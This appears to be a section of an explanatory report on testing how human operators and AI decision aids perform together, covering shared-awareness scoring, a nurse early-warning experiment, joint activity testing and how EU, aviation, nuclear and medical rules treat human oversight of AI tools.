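### Scoring what two parties share

To measure shared awareness, a researcher can put the same questions to both parties, keep only those that both need to answer, and calculate:

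shared awareness = questions that both answer correctly ÷ questions that both need to answer

For a tool, the "answers" are the values in its data at that moment. Gonzalez et al. considered using SAGAT for a similar purpose, to assess a computer model that stood in for a human operator.

Comparing two answers can give any of five results. In *Measuring and Predicting Shared Situation Awareness in Teams*, Saner, Bolstad and colleagues (2009) take these from earlier work by Debra Jones and Endsley. The table applies them to aircraft A and B when the controller has entered a descent that B's pilot never received.

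| Result | Question and true answer | Controller | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | What height is A at? 35,000 feet | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| Only the controller right | Has B's pilot asked to turn around a storm? Yes | Yes | No record |
| Only the tool right | What height is B at? 35,000 feet | 34,000 | 35,000 |
| Both wrong, same answer | What height will B's pilot hold? 35,000 feet | 33,000 | 33,000 |
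| Both wrong, different answers | How strong is B's headwind? 20 knots | None | 10 knots |

Suppose there are ten such questions. The controller and the tool are both right on five, share the same wrong answer on three, and differ on two. They agree on 80 per cent of the questions, but their shared awareness is only 50 per cent under the definition used by Saner and colleagues, who count awareness as shared only if it is also accurate. Jones and Endsley called identical wrong answers inaccurate but shared awareness. The stricter definition suits a safety test better, because the controller has a reason to look again if she and the tool disagree about B's height, but not if they make the same mistake.

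The score also needs a baseline. If the controller is right on 80 per cent of the questions and the tool on 90, they would both be right on about 72 per cent even if their errors were unrelated. If both guessed at yes-or-no questions, they would score about 25 per cent.

A score that counts only correct facts can overstate a person's awareness because it ignores false beliefs. Saner and colleagues give the example of someone who needs to know seven facts and reports five of them plus two false ones. She scores five out of seven, though either false belief might lead her to act wrongly. They also studied 17 people in a military rescue exercise, predicting that shared awareness would be higher among people closely connected to the team at its centre, but it was higher among those further away. With so few people, this result is mainly a warning against assuming that the people closest to the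 information share the most of it.

This score still leaves out when people come to share a correct picture and for how long. *From "Knowing What" to "Knowing When"*, a concept paper, points out that most measures have this gap. At Überlingen, a controller who learned of the TCAS order after the collision would have scored as well on a questionnaire after the event as one who learned of it in time. The score also leaves out what each party knows about the other. A researcher can add this for the operator by asking, "What height does the tool have for B?"

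### Nurses with an early-warning tool

Measured awareness predicts performance only moderately, so a test should also record what operators decide. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods published such a test with nurses in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They summarize the main results in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

The experiment had four conditions. In it, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. Good performance meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

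| Condition | What the AI added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing | Baseline |
| Prediction | The percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention | Large gains or large losses, depending on the prediction |
| Annotations | Highlights on the vital signs relevant to the patient's condition | A similar pattern, but weaker |
| Both | The percentage and the highlights | No significant difference from the prediction alone |

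Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading.

A loss of more than 100 per cent is possible because the measure is how well participants told emergencies from other patients. Suppose a nurse working alone gives emergencies an average concern rating of 7 and other patients a 3, a gap of four points. An improvement of 60 per cent would widen the gap to 6.4 points. A loss of 100 per cent would close it, and she could no longer tell the two groups apart. A loss of 120 per cent would mean that she worried slightly more about the other patients than about the emergencies.

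The algorithm did badly on some cases that nurses handled easily alone, and the nurses misjudged these cases when they were shown its misleading predictions. The researchers conclude from follow-up analyses that the participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that neither laziness nor a deliberate choice to leave the decision to the AI explains the results. This explanation is less certain than the drop in performance, because the experiment recorded only ratings and the researchers had to infer the thinking behind them.

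Licensed nurses made up under 3 per cent of the participants, too few to show whether experience protects people. The participants also worked from records and could not examine the patient or ask a colleague. The main figures describe the best and worst predictions in the test, so a hospital should not expect effects this large in routine use.

### Testing people and tools together

The nurse experiment is an example of joint activity testing, which Morey, Rayo and their colleagues developed at Ohio State University. According to Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, testers measure how people and machine perform together by choosing cases of increasing difficulty, including some where the tool does well and some where it does badly. Operators work through the cases with and without the tool, and the testers plot performance against difficulty.

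Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page that promotes the method for licensing, calls the result a joint performance graph. A sudden drop in the line shows brittleness, meaning the team copes well up to a point and then collapses. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), an outside review, adds that the graphs can describe a team's extensibility, which is roughly its ability to handle situations its designers did not plan for.

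Suppose testers try the conflict-detection tool in three situations and record the percentage of aircraft pairs that get the right decision. The figures are invented.

| Situation | Share of pairs | Controller alone | Tool alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 95% | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| Storms | 4% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Unrecorded descents | 1% | 85% | 20% | 40% |
| Average | 100% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 96.5% |

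The controller correctly handles fewer than half as many unrecorded descents with the tool as without it, even though the average supports buying the tool and even seems to support letting it work alone. Testers who picked 50 pairs at random would have a 61 per cent chance of including no unrecorded descents, so they have to include such cases deliberately.

Real experiments often show the same order as the last row. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. In one task, AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the combination 69 per cent, so people still gained 14 points from the AI. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool helps its nurses should compare the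 combination with the nurses alone. It needs to compare the combination with the tool alone only if it is considering removing the nurses from the decision, and then it must also look at the rare cases.

AI Frontiers gives three rules for such tests. Testers should study the AI together with people and look separately at cases where it excels, struggles and fails. They should also not count on patching each fault they find, because every test misses some faults and a patch can introduce new ones. Because some faults will remain, testers should record whether a controller followed wrong advice, how long she took to notice the error, and whether she still had time to correct it.

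The developers hope to use the graphs to predict how a team will cope in situations that nobody tested. This seems the least reliable part of the method. A graph of performance in worsening storms may predict performance in a worse storm, but it contains no information about an unrecorded descent. The researchers acknowledge that the tests are also slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone, and they are writing software to make the tests easier.

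Surveys of operators are cheaper, but they measure attitudes rather than performance. In *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, Jirak and colleagues (2026) showed seafarers and nautical students collision scenarios with advice from a simulated assistant. The 66 people who completed the survey were moderately favourable towards the assistant and trusted it about equally in simple and dense traffic. Because the assistant was always right, the survey could not show whether they would have noticed a wrong recommendation. Some respondents raised that danger, mentioning faulty sensors and junior officers who stop thinking for themselves.

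Users' opinions can also be wrong about a tool's simple effects, such as speed. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been 20 per cent faster. Tests in live work are even rarer. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found 13 reports on systems that met its criteria, only two of which evaluated nurses and AI working together in practice.

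### When a tool helps on average

The results of a joint test can show how accurate a tool has to be before it is worth using. Let g be the average gain in performance when the advice is right, l the average loss when it is wrong, and r the share of advice that is right. The tool helps on average when the gains outweigh the losses:

r × g > (1 − r) × l

Rearranged, this becomes:

r > l ÷ (g + l)

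Suppose g = 0.6 and l = 1.0, which are close to the extremes in the nurse experiment. The tool then has to be right more than 1.0 ÷ 1.6 = 62.5 per cent of the time. If a wrong prediction did no more harm than a right one did good, 50 per cent would be enough. The thresholds given earlier for chatbot answers and photographs of moles follow from the same rule.

The numbers are only illustrative because g and l are supposed to be averages, but the nurse figures come from the most accurate and most misleading predictions, and many real predictions fall between the two. As with the earlier thresholds, l may rise with r, because people may check less as a tool improves.

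At 90 per cent accuracy, these numbers give an average performance gain of 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.44, or 44 per cent. This average treats every patient alike. Suppose the wrong predictions mostly concern patients who are deteriorating fast, so that a unit of lost performance does 20 times as much harm as a unit gained does good. The loss then counts as 20 instead of 1, and the break-even accuracy rises to 20 ÷ 20.6, or about 97 per cent, so a tool with 90 per cent accuracy would do more harm than good.

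### What the rules ask for

Regulators can require that operators be able to overrule a tool, or they can require evidence that operators actually overrule it when it is wrong. The first requirement is much easier to meet, because a maker can meet it by adding an override button.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mostly of the first kind. It requires makers to design AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that rank emergency calls, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also explicitly requires makers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system supplies information or recommendations for a human decision.

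Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the aid's wrong instructions despite a warning. In a related criticism, Morey and his colleagues write in AI Frontiers that Article 14 calls for oversight but does not examine how AI shapes human decisions.

Article 9 of the Act partly fills the gap by requiring makers to test that high-risk systems work consistently for their purpose and meet the Act's other requirements, including Article 14. A regulator could reasonably read this as requiring tests of whether people can oversee the system. But the Act does not prescribe a test with operators, let alone one in which the tool gives wrong advice.

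None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The Act excludes military systems, so it would not cover a European equivalent of Patriot or Maven. It also leaves most of aviation to aviation law, though lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when writing that law.

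The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than the Act on shared awareness. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning divides human–AI teaming into cooperation, where the AI carries out tasks that people assigned to it in advance, and collaboration, where people and the AI work jointly towards a goal and can reassign tasks as they go. EASA says collaboration requires shared situation awareness, and it asks designers of collaborative systems to support it. Nobody has shown that an AI system can share awareness as a colleague does, so a maker would do better to demonstrate something specific, such as that the pilot and the system are using the same cleared altitude.

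The guidance is not binding. In November 2025, EASA followed it with NPA 2025-07, its first proposal for rules on AI, which sets out specifications for trustworthy AI, including human factors. The proposal covers AI that assists people and AI that teams with them, but not more autonomous systems.

An older aviation rule, EASA's certification specification 25.1302, requires makers of large aeroplanes to show that trained crews can safely use each piece of cockpit equipment, both on its own and in combination with other equipment. The equipment must behave predictably and unambiguously, and let the crew intervene. For new or complex equipment, makers usually have to supply evidence from pilots using it in a simulator or an aircraft. The rule doesn't mention AI, but a design that left pilots unsure whether the autothrottle was controlling speed would have trouble meeting it.

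Nuclear power has the most explicit tests. US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff review control-room designs using a guide, NUREG-0711, which calls for an "integrated system validation". Crews run realistic scenarios in a simulator, including some in which instruments or displays fail. Testers measure the plant's performance and the crew's performance, workload and situation awareness. The guide is not law, but an applicant who skips the validation has to justify doing so. The validation comes close to a joint activity test, although operators can notice a visibly failed display more easily than a wrong answer that an AI tool presents with confidence.

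In 2016 guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that makers of medical devices whose misuse could cause serious harm test them with at least 15 people from each group of users. A test with 15 people has a 96 per cent chance of revealing a problem that affects one user in five, but only a 14 per cent chance of revealing one that affects one in a hundred. Some software that advises clinicians is not regulated as a medical device in the United States. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The experiments on explanations give little reason to think that this is enough to catch errors.

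| Rule or guidance | Must a person be able to intervene? | Does it call for tests with operators? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | Yes | It requires testing, but does not specify tests with operators |
| EASA specification 25.1302 | Yes | It requires evidence that crews can use the equipment, usually from pilots when the equipment is new or complex |
| US nuclear guide NUREG-0711 | The control room as a whole must support safe operation | Yes, with full crews in a simulator |
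| US medical-device guidance (2016) | No general requirement | Yes, as a recommendation for devices where misuse could do serious harm |

The timing of a test also matters, because a maker who learns early that pilots misread a display can still redesign it cheaply. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) notes that the FAA generally gets involved early in the development of an aircraft system, while the US road-safety regulator tends to get involved near the end.

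The committee also notes that tools that read medical images commonly advise a doctor, who remains responsible for the patient, while many safety rules in other fields call for makers to show that a system is safe without human intervention before anyone uses it. The committee wants makers to bear that burden of proof more widely, so that regulators don't have to wait for accidents. The same principle suggests that if a maker counts the doctor as a safeguard against the tool's errors, it should show how many of those errors doctors catch.

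Software updates make any such proof temporary. Most safety rules require makers to test a system again when they change it. The National Academies committee expects machine learning to need broader requirements, because its models may change often and the conditions around them change too. Repeating a study with 450 participants after every update would be impractical. A hospital could instead keep a set of difficult cases and have a small group of nurses work through it with each new version. It would need to replace some of the cases each time so that the nurses don't learn the answers.
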